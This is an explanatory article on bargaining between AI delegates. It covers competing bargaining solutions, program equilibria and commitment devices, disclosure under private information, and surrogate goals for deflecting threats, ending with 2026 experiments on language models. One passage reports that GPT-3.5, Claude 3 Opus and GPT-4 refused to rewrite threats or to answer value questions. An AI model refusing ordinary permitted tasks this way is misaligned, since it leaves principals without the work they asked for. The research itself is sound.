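A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the coco value's treatment of Chicken. They argue that an agent that can choose any policy could have chosen to drive straight ahead if the talks failed, and should do so if this gets it a better deal, so the threat is a real possibility. The commenter also suggests basing the disagreement point on what happens when talks actually break down, but nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid.

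The ROSE value can also treat an ordinary refusal to trade like a threat. Suppose a baker can hand over a loaf or throw it away, and the customer can only offer money. Once the loaf exists, the baker gains nothing from either choice, so under the ROSE value the customer pays almost nothing. Under the coco value, they would split the benefit evenly. A baker who expected the ROSE value would need a contract before buying flour to be sure of recovering the cost.

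Diffractor does not claim to have settled the matter. The proof that no other rule has the desired properties covers only a special case in which one side can do nothing except pay. Some threats still earn a reward, but it is proportional to what the threatener would gain by carrying them out, not to the harm they would do. Without side payments, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the players would have to bargain over which one to use.

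### When each side prefers a different rule

Each of these rules would prevent a clash if both delegates used it. In the asymmetric Chicken without side payments, however, A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B does better under the Nash solution. If A demands the 2.45 it would get under Kalai-Smorodinsky and B demands the 5 it would get under Nash, the demands add up to 7.45, but only 6 is available. If neither backs down, they get (-9, -3). The two AIs in Kokotajlo's example go to war over the same disagreement, because one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

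Each firm can defend its choice with a reasonable axiom, so neither is necessarily acting in bad faith. A can say that a side should not lose when its options improve, and B can say that deals nobody would choose should not affect the result. How people actually bargain does not settle which rule is right, because different procedures lead to different rules. If two sides take turns making offers, the outcome approximates the Nash solution. In Dutta's model, each side is penalized for conceding, and only one division remains as the penalties rise without limit. That division follows a third rule, proposed by Kalai in 1977, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion. Delegates that disagreed about the right rule could also disagree about which procedure they were following.

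Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when separately trained agents have different ideas of a good outcome. They used small learning agents, years before today's language-model delegates. One of their games is a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach they get (4, 1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2, 2), and otherwise they get nothing. Three reasonable standards lead to three different agreements in this game. Bach has the largest total payoff, Stravinsky has the most equal payoffs, and tossing a coin between the two gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the largest product.

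Some agents learned to maximise a stated welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the pair, and to punish a partner that defected. One function was the sum of the two payoffs, and another also penalised inequality. Other agents had no stated welfare function but took account of how their opponent was learning. Stastny and colleagues compared pairs that had trained together with pairs trained separately.

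In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric bargaining games, performance dropped slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the asymmetric coin game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer division for cheating and punished it.

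Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent that noticed its partner following a different function drew again from its list, and punished only behaviour that matched none of the functions on it. These agents did much better, and failed to coordinate only when the two lists had no function in common. But an agent that accepted either function ended up following its partner's preferred one whenever the partner accepted only that one. A principal who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to deploy an inflexible delegate, and two such delegates will clash.

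Every agent in the experiment knew all of the other's payoffs, which real principals would often conceal, and the researchers wrote the lists by hand. The experiment still shows that a shared rule matters more when a game is asymmetric. In a symmetric game, every rule that treats the players alike gives the same even split, provided they can toss a coin. Such rules can also exclude extreme claims. If two efficient deals give (15, 10) and (1, 11), for example, no impartial rule selects the second, but impartial rules still disagree about less extreme cases.

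### Refusing unfair offers with some probability

A delegate that always insists on its own idea of fairness risks a crash whenever the other side's idea differs, and one that always gives in can be exploited. As a compromise, Yudkowsky has proposed on LessWrong that a delegate should accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side does not gain by making it.

Suppose that in the original Chicken B regards 3 each as fair, but A demands 5 and offers B 1. If B accepts with probability p and they otherwise crash, A expects 5p - 9(1 - p), or 14p - 9. This is less than 3 if p is below 6/7, so B should refuse slightly more than one such offer in seven. A purely selfish A that knows this, and believes B will follow these odds, will make the fair offer instead. The smaller the disagreement, the less often B has to refuse. If A demands 3.1, refusing 1% of the time is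 enough, so two delegates with nearly the same idea of fairness will nearly always reach a deal.

Both sides lose when the disagreement is large and sincere. In the asymmetric game, suppose B demands 5 because it believes in the Nash solution, while A thinks that B deserves only 3.55. A will accept with a probability just below 9/11. B's expected payoff is then about 3.55, no more than A considers fair, but A's own is about -0.82, whereas always accepting would have given it 1. They crash 18% of the time, which is far better than the certain crash that follows if both insist on their demands, but still a serious risk because a crash is so harmful in this game.

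An earlier version of the idea, by Yudkowsky, used deliberately wasteful deals instead of the lottery. A delegate may accept less than its fair share, but only if the other side also gets slightly less than the delegate thinks that side deserves. In the asymmetric game, A would accept less than 2.45 only if B got no more than about 3.55, and B would accept less than 5 only if A got no more than about 1. They could meet near (1, 3.55) by leaving some of the machines idle. The waste is about 1.45, the amount by which their original demands exceeded 6.

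A gains nothing by exaggerating under this scheme, because B's idea of fairness limits what A receives. But A receives only 1, which it would also have received by giving in. That is its lowest payoff in any efficient deal, called the Pareto meet minimum in later work on renegotiation. If B sincerely believes in the Nash solution and will not reconsider, A's firmness therefore only lowers B's payoff. A benefits from being firm only if this leads B, or others who learn of it, to demand less.

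## Conditional commitments and the efficient outcomes they can support

A bargaining solution can identify a split for two delegates to aim for, but it gives neither a reason to keep to it. If the firms in Chicken agree to share the machines at (3, 3), each can still gain 2 points by daring. A court-enforced contract would remove that temptation. The firms could also remove it if each committed to swerve only on condition that the other had made the same commitment.

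Computer programs can make such commitments precise. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma and a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

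In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the firms' game, each firm gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each firm gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 2. The same holds for A, so neither firm can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once and defecting is the dominant action in the original game.

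Commitments that refer to each other can easily become circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The identity rule avoids this problem because the program responds to the other program's text rather than to the action it will choose.

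### Punishment levels and the splits they allow

The rule for Chicken is to swerve if the other program is identical and to dare otherwise. If both firms submit this program, both programs swerve and each firm gets 3. If one firm submits a different program, the other firm's program dares, so the firm that deviated gets 1 if its own program swerves and -9 if its own program dares.

That payoff of 1 is the firm's punishment level, the lowest payoff to which the other side can hold it when it makes its best reply. In symbols, A's punishment level is

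vA = min over sB of max over sA of uA(sA, sB),

where sA and sB are the two sides' strategies, which may be mixed, and uA is A's payoff. If B dares with probability p, A's best reply gives it the larger of 5 - 14p and 3 - 2p. Both fall as p rises, so B punishes A most by daring for certain, and A then gets 1 by swerving. By symmetry, vB is also 1. Each firm can also guarantee itself this much without knowing anything about the other, because swerving never pays less than 1.

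Tennenholtz proves that a pair of payoffs (xA, xB) can result from a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of independent mixed strategies yields those payoffs, and xA ≥ vA and xB ≥ vB. Economists call results like this folk theorems because the original one, about repeated games, was widely known in the field before anyone published it.

The proof generalises the identity rule. To reach a particular pair of payoffs, both firms submit the same text, which sets out what each firm should do if the programs match and how each should punish the other if they don't. If one firm submits a different text, the other's program holds it to at most its punishment level. It would have received at least that much by submitting the agreed text, so it has no reason to deviate. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a firm less than 1, since the firm could submit a program that always swerves.

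In Chicken, the theorem covers every efficient split from (1, 5) to (5, 1). One firm swerves for certain and the other dares with whatever probability produces the split. Some examples:

| Agreed payoffs | A's action if the programs match | B's action if the programs match |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | Dare | Swerve |
| (4, 2) | Dare half the time | Swerve |
| (3, 3) | Swerve | Swerve |
| (2, 4) | Swerve | Dare half the time |
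| (1, 5) | Swerve | Dare |

In every row, each program dares if their texts differ. At (5, 1), B gets exactly its punishment level, so its best deviation would give it the same payoff.

Independent randomising is enough for Chicken but not for every game. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and the most they can both expect is 3.125 each.

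Kalai and colleagues close this gap for all finite two-player games. They show that a single set of commitment devices can support every payoff pair the players could reach through a lottery over outcomes, including lotteries that coordinate their actions, as long as xA ≥ vA and xB ≥ vB. Each player submits a proposed lottery, a fallback action and a number between 0 and 1. If both propose the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. Otherwise both play their fallbacks.

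For example, the two firms in Chicken might both propose a fair coin toss in which A dares if the remainder is below 0.5 and B dares otherwise. If A submits 0.8 and B submits 0.45, the sum is 1.25 and the remainder is 0.25, so A dares and B swerves. As long as one firm picks its number at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other submits, so neither firm can rig the draw and they don't need anyone else to toss the coin.

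### Unused threats and the choice of split

In the efficient equilibria, each firm promises to play its agreed part against a matching program and threatens to dare against any other. Neither firm carries out its threat. Schelling's lone threatener uses a commitment to take the larger share. Here, each firm's threat deters the other from departing from the agreed outcome, so threats can support an even split as well as a lopsided one.

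The theorem doesn't determine which split the firms will reach or guarantee that it will be efficient. Two matching programs could each dare about 41% of the time. The firms would crash about one time in six and each expect a payoff of only 1. But a firm that submitted a different program would also get at most 1, so this wasteful outcome is an equilibrium too.

The firms now have to coordinate on a commitment, in this case a program, instead of an equilibrium. The delegation contracts that Fershtman and colleagues studied raise the same problem. If A submits the program for (5, 1) and B submits the program for (1, 5), the texts differ, so both programs punish and the firms crash. A bargaining solution could pick out one program, but only if both firms accepted the same solution. Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that folk theorems in general do not specify how the players would agree on one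 efficient outcome.

Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both sign it. The buyer and seller are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think they are fairly likely to do so after a non-binding conversation. This is plausible when the contracts differ mainly in wording. If the contracts also differ in who gets more, each side has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers.

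More flexible programs can also miscoordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example about scheduling a meeting, which carries over to Chicken. Suppose A thinks B will submit either "always dare" or a flexible program that swerves if A's code is "always dare" and dares against everything else. A's best reply to the flexible program is "always dare", which gives A 5. A should therefore submit "always dare" if it thinks the probability that B submits the flexible program is above 5/7. B may reason the same way, in which case both submit "always dare" and crash, although each program could have read the other.

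### What the programs need in order to work

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two communities might write slightly different versions of the rule and end up defecting against each other. Each firm would lose 1 point from this mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma, getting 2 instead of 3, and would lose 12 points in Chicken.

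*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability it cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs the other program to see how it acts against it, and copies that action. If two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. If the probability of cooperating at once is 5%, the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the next, so the first program cooperates too.

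In Chicken, two programs of this kind both swerve, even if different people wrote them in different programming styles. Against a program that always dares, the copying program dares 95% of the time, so its opponent expects a payoff of about -8.3. An opponent could still gain by daring very rarely, because the copying program swerves without checking 5% of the time, but the gain is less than a thousandth of a point.

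Copying suits the even split, in which both sides do the same thing. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to other splits and to more than two players, where simple copying fails. A program with two opponents would have to simulate both, and each simulation would start two more, so the number of simulations could grow without end. In their version, the programs read a shared random sequence that determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game they simulate. Each program then responds to the history of that game. They prove that this can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their punishment level. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't support all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

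Other programs look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for such a proof up to a fixed length. If two copies can search for long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. Simulation only requires running the opponent, but Cooper and colleagues object that proof search may be impractical if the opponent is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about the network's output.

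Programs also have to finish running. If each program starts by running the other and never cooperates without checking, neither ever produces an action. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions the option of assigning a default action, such as defecting, to any program that fails to finish. The choice of default matters more in Chicken, where two programs that failed to finish would crash if the default action were Dare.

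The programs must also be readable. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. If that belief is the same whatever the other side submits, a program can't reward or punish the other side's choice, and the players are again playing the original game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed an equilibrium to sustain more cooperation.

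Finally, both sides have to take part, and on equal terms. In Kalai and colleagues' model, a player can choose an ordinary action instead of a conditional commitment. Declining to commit doesn't break the equilibrium in Chicken, because the other firm's device then plays Dare and the firm that declined gets at most 1. But the folk theorems assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously, so they don't remove the advantage of a firm that can visibly commit first.

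### When side payments make agreement harder

A program can react to the other side's choice of program, whereas many everyday promises depend only on what people do, as when a donor offers to match other donations. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study such promises in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. Two players first announce binding payments that they will make to each other if certain actions occur, and then play the game. They show that the players may not reach an efficient outcome, even though there are no hidden facts and promising costs nothing, because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

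In one example, two people decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. If both contribute, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. A lone contributor gets -1 and the other person gets 4. If each offers to pay the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute. But the first person can do better by instead offering to pay the second slightly more than 1 for each contribution that either of them makes. The second person then contributes alone, and the first gets almost 3 instead of 2. The efficient pair of offers is therefore not an equilibrium.

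Jackson and Wilkie compare what each player gets with its "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. In Chicken, A could promise to pay B 11 if A swerves while B dares. If B dared, swerving would then give A -10, which is worse than the -9 from a crash, so A would dare whatever B did. B would therefore swerve, and A would get 5 without paying anything. The same reasoning applies to B, so each firm's solo payoff is 5.

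If both firms can make promises, B can respond to A's promise by promising A 11 in the same case, which cancels A's payment. B can then also promise to pay A 11 if B swerves while A dares. Now B is the one sure to dare, and B gets 5. Whatever one firm has promised, the other can cancel it and secure its solo payoff, so an equilibrium with promises that aren't random would have to give each firm at least 5. The firms have only 6 to share, so in any equilibrium at least one firm must choose its promises at random. Jackson and Wilkie find that random promises do not restore efficiency in many of their examples, but leave open whether this is always so.

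Side payments help in a game where the players only need to choose the same option and both prefer the same one, because they remove the worse equilibrium. But in another example, the players have an efficient equilibrium at (2, 2) and lose it once they can make promises, because each has a solo payoff of 3. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that offers made in turn allow more efficiency of a certain type than simultaneous offers. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where unrestricted promises fail, people will tend to develop institutions, such as limits on which side contracts are allowed.

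### Private information

So far, both sides have known each other's payoffs. Real bargainers often don't, and this can make efficient agreement impossible even if both sides can make binding commitments. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the classic result in 1983, for a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If their possible valuations overlap, so that neither can be sure a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it.

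An example with two possible valuations on each side shows why. Suppose an item is worth either 10 or 1 to the buyer and either 0 or 9 to the seller, with all four combinations equally likely. The two should trade unless the item is worth 1 to the buyer and 9 to the seller. The gains from trade are then 10 in one case, 1 in two cases and 0 in the last, an average of 3.

A buyer who values the item at 1 should get it half the time, and won't agree to pay more than 0.5 on average. A buyer who values it at 10 could pretend to value it at 1. They would then get the item half the time, which is worth 5 to them, and pay at most 0.5 on average, so they will tell the truth only if they expect to gain at least 4.5 by doing so. By the same reasoning, a seller with a cost of 0 could pretend that it was 9, and must also expect to gain at least 4.5 from telling the truth. Half of all buyers value the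 item at 10 and half of all sellers have a cost of 0, so for everyone to be honest, each side must gain at least 2.25 on average, or 4.5 in total. Trade produces an average total gain of only 3, so any procedure must either lose some worthwhile sales or give someone a reason to lie.

Conditional commitments alone don't solve this. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to players with private information. But the equilibria must still be incentive compatible, meaning no player can gain by misreporting what they know.

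DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove this restriction by letting players prove what they know. Each player's device chooses an action and whether to reveal the player's private information, and both choices can depend on the other player's device. If the devices match, they reveal everything to each other and play the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different device, the other player's device reveals nothing and punishes it. They prove that these devices can support any payoffs the players can reach, including efficient ones, as long as each player, given its private information, expects at least as much as it would get if punished.

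In the sale, the buyer's device could reveal the buyer's valuation only to a device that also reveals the seller's cost and will trade at the midpoint between them. A buyer who values the item at 10 can't pretend to value it at 1, because disclosures must be true. Refusing to disclose means no sale and a payoff of 0, which is never better than trading at the midpoint. The buyer and seller therefore make every worthwhile sale and share the full average gain of 3.

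Without conditional commitments, being able to prove facts about oneself is not always enough to avoid conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton show this by adapting a model of war in which one country makes an offer without knowing whether the other's army is strong. Inspectors could confirm a strong country's strength and help it get a better settlement, but they would also learn the location of a weak point, which the first country could then attack. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection, receive an offer suited to a weak one, and go to war. It could safely open up to a device that was committed not to exploit what it learned.

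The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each side must be able to prove its private information and unable to fake it. Both sides must start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and must see the same random signal. They must also be able to verify each other's devices, although reading a device's code might expose the private information the device was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the two agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that passes on only what their devices permit.

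DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a version that, like Oesterheld's program, responds to what other programs do instead of requiring identical code. It sometimes discloses and cooperates without checking, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If it skips the check with probability 1% and no payoff in the game is above 10, a player can gain at most about 0.2 by deviating. They describe the scheme as an ideal that present-day AI systems and human institutions can't meet, and add that separately developed systems might be unable to verify each other's commitments.

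## Surrogate goals: directing threats at something harmless

The punishments in a program equilibrium deter the other side, so neither program has to carry them out. But real bargainers make mistakes. A threatener may wrongly expect its target to give in, or a target may mistake a serious threat for a bluff, and the threatener may then carry out the threat. To limit the harm, the principal can give its delegate a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about but the delegate protects as it would the principal's real interests. If the other side aims its threats at the surrogate goal instead of those interests, the principal loses nothing when a threat is carried out.

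Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the centre's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* was the first published account, in 2017, and coined the term. Its example is an agent that wants money but cares more about staying alive, so it is vulnerable to death threats. The agent changes its own goals so that it also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants its money can now threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still pay, but if it refuses, the worst result is a useless sphere.

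### How a harmless threat replaces a harmful one

Suppose Alice wants Bob to stop a campaign, and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business if he refuses. The adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales. Stopping the campaign would cost him $300 and be worth $200 to Alice. Bob's delegate should therefore concede if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that Alice will run the adverts.

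The target may find that chance hard to judge. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that a threatener may gain something, such as a reputation, by carrying out a threat, and that only the threatener may know how much this is worth. The target then has to guess, and sometimes it refuses and the threat is carried out.

Suppose that Bob's delegate concedes to 70% of threats like this one, and that Alice runs the adverts after half of the refusals. Out of 100 threats, 70 succeed and 15 end in adverts. Bob loses $360 per threat on average, and Alice gains $125.

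Bob now makes his delegate mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds her buying $100 of adverts. If she threatens to burn the money, the delegate again concedes 70% of the time, and she carries out the threat after half of the refusals. Burning the money costs her the same as buying the adverts, so she still gains $125 on average. Bob's average loss drops to $210, because he now loses only what he concedes.

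The delegate has to concede equally often to both threats. The table shows what happens if it concedes more often, or less often, to Alice's threat to burn money than to the other threat.

| Alice's threat | Delegate concedes | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 70% | $125 | $360 |
| Burning money | 70% | $125 | $210 |
| Burning money | 50% | $75 | $150 |
| Burning money | 90% | $175 | $270 |

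If the delegate concedes only half the time, Alice does better by threatening adverts, and Bob is back to losing $360. If it concedes 90% of the time, Alice will threaten to burn money, but Bob gives in more often than he needs to and Alice has more reason to threaten him at all. Baumann therefore argues that a surrogate goal should be as close as possible to "threatener-neutral", meaning that it leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were.

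This aim is more modest than that of refusing all threats, which is meant to stop Alice from making them. A surrogate goal does nothing to protect the $210. But if Alice doesn't notice that Bob has a policy of refusal and threatens adverts anyway, Bob loses $500 on average. Baumann adds that refusing threats makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish anyone who adopts the policy, and they would direct the punishment at something the target really values. A neutral surrogate goal gives them no such reason. He suggests that an agent might adopt one before considering tougher policies, so that any punishment for those policies would be directed at the surrogate goal.

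### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

If both threats work equally well and cost the same, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to buying adverts, so Bob can offer her a small inducement to burn money instead. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes this with a cost ratio. The ratio is 1.01 if, for any demand, Bob's delegate is as likely to concede when Alice threatens to burn $100 as when she makes an equally credible threat to buy $101 of adverts. By threatening to burn money, Alice can then get the same response while risking a dollar less. DiGiovanni calls the delegate's policy "concession-equivalent" if the ratio is only slightly above 1. Alice might demand very slightly more, but Bob has far more to gain from avoiding the adverts.

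This works even if the delegate has no feelings about burned money, as long as its policy for responding to threats has the right ratio and Alice believes it will follow that policy.

Even small doubts about the surrogate goal can greatly increase the discount Alice needs. Suppose that if she is wrong about the goal, Bob's delegate will ignore her threat to burn money, and she can't then threaten adverts instead. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that she is wrong, she prefers the surrogate threat only if it costs her less than about $89, so the ratio must be at least 1.13. At 5%, the ratio must be about 2.1. Above 11%, no ratio is high enough, because even a free threat to do something harmless would be worth less to her than the threat to run adverts. With these numbers, Bob would do better to give Alice good evidence about his delegate than to offer her a larger discount.

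Private information has a similar effect. Alice may know that the adverts would damage her own reputation, or that a friend would run them for nothing. Bob can't set exactly the right ratio if he doesn't know what each threat would cost her. Baumann models this with the Nash bargaining solution. If a threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and its credibility is c (from 0 to 1), the target pays

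c(T - C)/2.

If the threat is fully credible, each point by which it becomes cheaper for the threatener therefore costs the target half a point.

In Baumann's example, the threatener's costs for the two threats are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the threat with the lower cost. The target can lower the surrogate threat's average cost, which deflects more threats but raises the average payment. The last column below gives the target's net benefit for a fully credible threat that would do 50 points of harm and that the threatener carries out a tenth of the time.

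| Average discount on the surrogate threat | Threats deflected | Average extra payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 3.41 |

A discount of about 2 is best here. Deflecting the last few threats loses the target more than it saves, because the target also concedes more in response to all the others. If the threat would do only 2 points of harm, the extra concessions outweigh the benefit in every row. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats that would be disastrous if carried out, which is the case Baumann had in mind.

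### What makes a good surrogate goal

If Alice thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, she will threaten adverts as before. Bob's delegate still cares about the adverts, so Bob is no worse off than without the goal, but he gains nothing from it. To benefit, he needs a way to convince her that the goal is real.

Baumann points out that once a delegate has a surrogate goal, it would rather hide the goal, since people who know about it can threaten it. An agent should therefore announce a surrogate goal before adopting it. This may be easier for AI systems than for people, because a threatener might be able to simulate the delegate accurately, and a developer could build in the surrogate goal from the start instead of adding it later.

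Where such evidence is missing, people usually learn what an agent wants by watching what it does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that this conflicts with the requirement that the surrogate goal should not distract the delegate from its real work. A delegate that never spends anything to keep money from burning looks like one that doesn't care whether it burns. Bob could make the goal more believable by having the delegate spend a little on fire prevention, but that money would be wasted.

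A surrogate goal about the platinum sphere doesn't distract Bob's delegate, because nobody makes spheres of that size by accident. People burn money more often, so the delegate should object to it only when someone does it to carry out a threat. Baumann calls a goal that takes effect only under threat "dormant". A delegate with a dormant goal has to tell threats apart from ordinary trade, which is difficult without an agreed baseline.

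The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the real one. If an agent that feared death threats adopted the goal of preventing murder, a death threat would target both goals and become more effective. Baumann also advises against an all-or-nothing goal, such as preventing a single sphere from existing, because a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes would have to add the original threat. It is better if the delegate minds larger spheres or larger sums of burned money more, so that the threatener can raise the stakes without hurting anyone.

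Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and thought it would fail because the agent would not keep the surrogate goal. An agent that truly cares about preventing spheres has the same reason to protect that goal from threats as it once had to protect its life. It could adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, or delete the first to stop attracting threats. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, though he is unsure how best to arrange this. He thinks an updateless agent would avoid the problem, because it could follow a policy of taking threats to create spheres seriously without changing what it values.

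### Experiments with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer reported what they believed to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. The models were 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.

The team used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. The team sampled 20 responses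 per scenario from each model to estimate how often the model would give in.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The team suspects that this is because the models' training text probably contains few truly pointless threats. A character who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread probably has some reason to think that the other person will mind. Before the tests, the team therefore told the models to ignore silly or empty threats and to give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. The results describe how models behave under these instructions, not how an ordinary assistant would respond to a threat.

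The team compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- A simple prompt told the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of the desired responses. The team used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.
- A three-step method used separate conversations with the model. One checked whether somebody was threatening to burn their own money. If so, another rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and a third responded to the rewritten version.

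The three-step method leaves the surrogate goal out of the conversation in which the model decides whether to give in. The threat appears there as an ordinary one, so the model can't reason that burned money is harmless and hold out for more. If the model responds wrongly, the cause is usually a mistake in detecting or rewriting the threat.

The team compared how often a model gave in to ordinary threats before the change with how often it gave in to surrogate threats afterwards. They defined the error as the average squared difference across all scenarios, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was using it as a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash or an art installation that burned money as a protest. These tested whether the models had started putting too much weight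 on saving banknotes in general.

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to surrogate threats as to ordinary ones | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
| Change in responses to ordinary threats | Substantial | None detectable | None detectable |
| Typical change in the non-threat scenarios | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
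| Effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | Sometimes a clear drop | None or very small | None or very small |

Fine-tuning matched the desired responses most closely, but the three-step method had fewer side effects, and the team favours it overall. Neither method made the models give in more often to pointless threats, while the simple prompt had inconsistent effects. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own earlier responses than from those of the more capable GPT-4. This finding may be useful to a principal who wants a delegate to keep its existing way of bargaining and change only what it protects.

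Refusals caused several problems. GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that the team had usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on the general tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores on the same tests did not fall, but the simple prompt made it far more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. A delegate that refuses to discuss a threat has not responded as its principal intended, and the other side may treat its silence as defiance.

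The experiments test only how the target responds to threats. No threatener chose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, so the experiments can't show whether a real counterpart would believe in the surrogate goal and switch. The models also had only two responses to choose from and made one decision each. The team suggests that later tests could measure how much other agents extract from a delegate with each kind of threat. Newer models might follow a simple prompt more reliably, but in these tests greater general ability did not consistently prevent side effects.

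### Will the target make bolder demands?

A surrogate goal works as intended only if the delegate bargains as it would without one. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argues that this condition is often unrealistic. The usual analysis covers a single threat, as if the principals had sent out their delegates before anyone had heard of surrogate goals. In practice, principals who know that conflict has become harmless may choose or train their delegates differently.

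His example is a merchant whose caravan crosses territory held by bandits. If the bandits attack with real weapons and the caravan gives in, each side gets 3. If the caravan resists, each gets -2. Suppose the merchant promises to treat toy weapons as if they were real, and the bandits can decide whether to use toy ones. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

| | Bandits use real weapons | Bandits use toy weapons |
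|---|---|---|
| Merchant orders the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant orders the caravan to resist | -2, -2 | 9, -1 |

If the caravan kept giving in, toy weapons would raise both payoffs from 3 to 4. But the merchant does better by ordering the caravan to resist toy weapons. The bandits then get -1, which is 4 points less than in the original outcome but still better than a real fight, so the only equilibrium is (9, -1). If the bandits foresee this and can visibly commit to using only real weapons, they will, the caravan will give in, and the surrogate goal will have achieved nothing.

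Because it may seem good for bandits to lose, Kovařík changes the story so that the other side is a group of rangers who keep monsters out of the forest. If the rangers expect to get -1, they leave, the merchant stops sending caravans, and the payoffs are 0 and 1 instead of 3 each. He also points out that nobody has to plan this, since stubborn caravans will become more common if the merchants who use them earn more.

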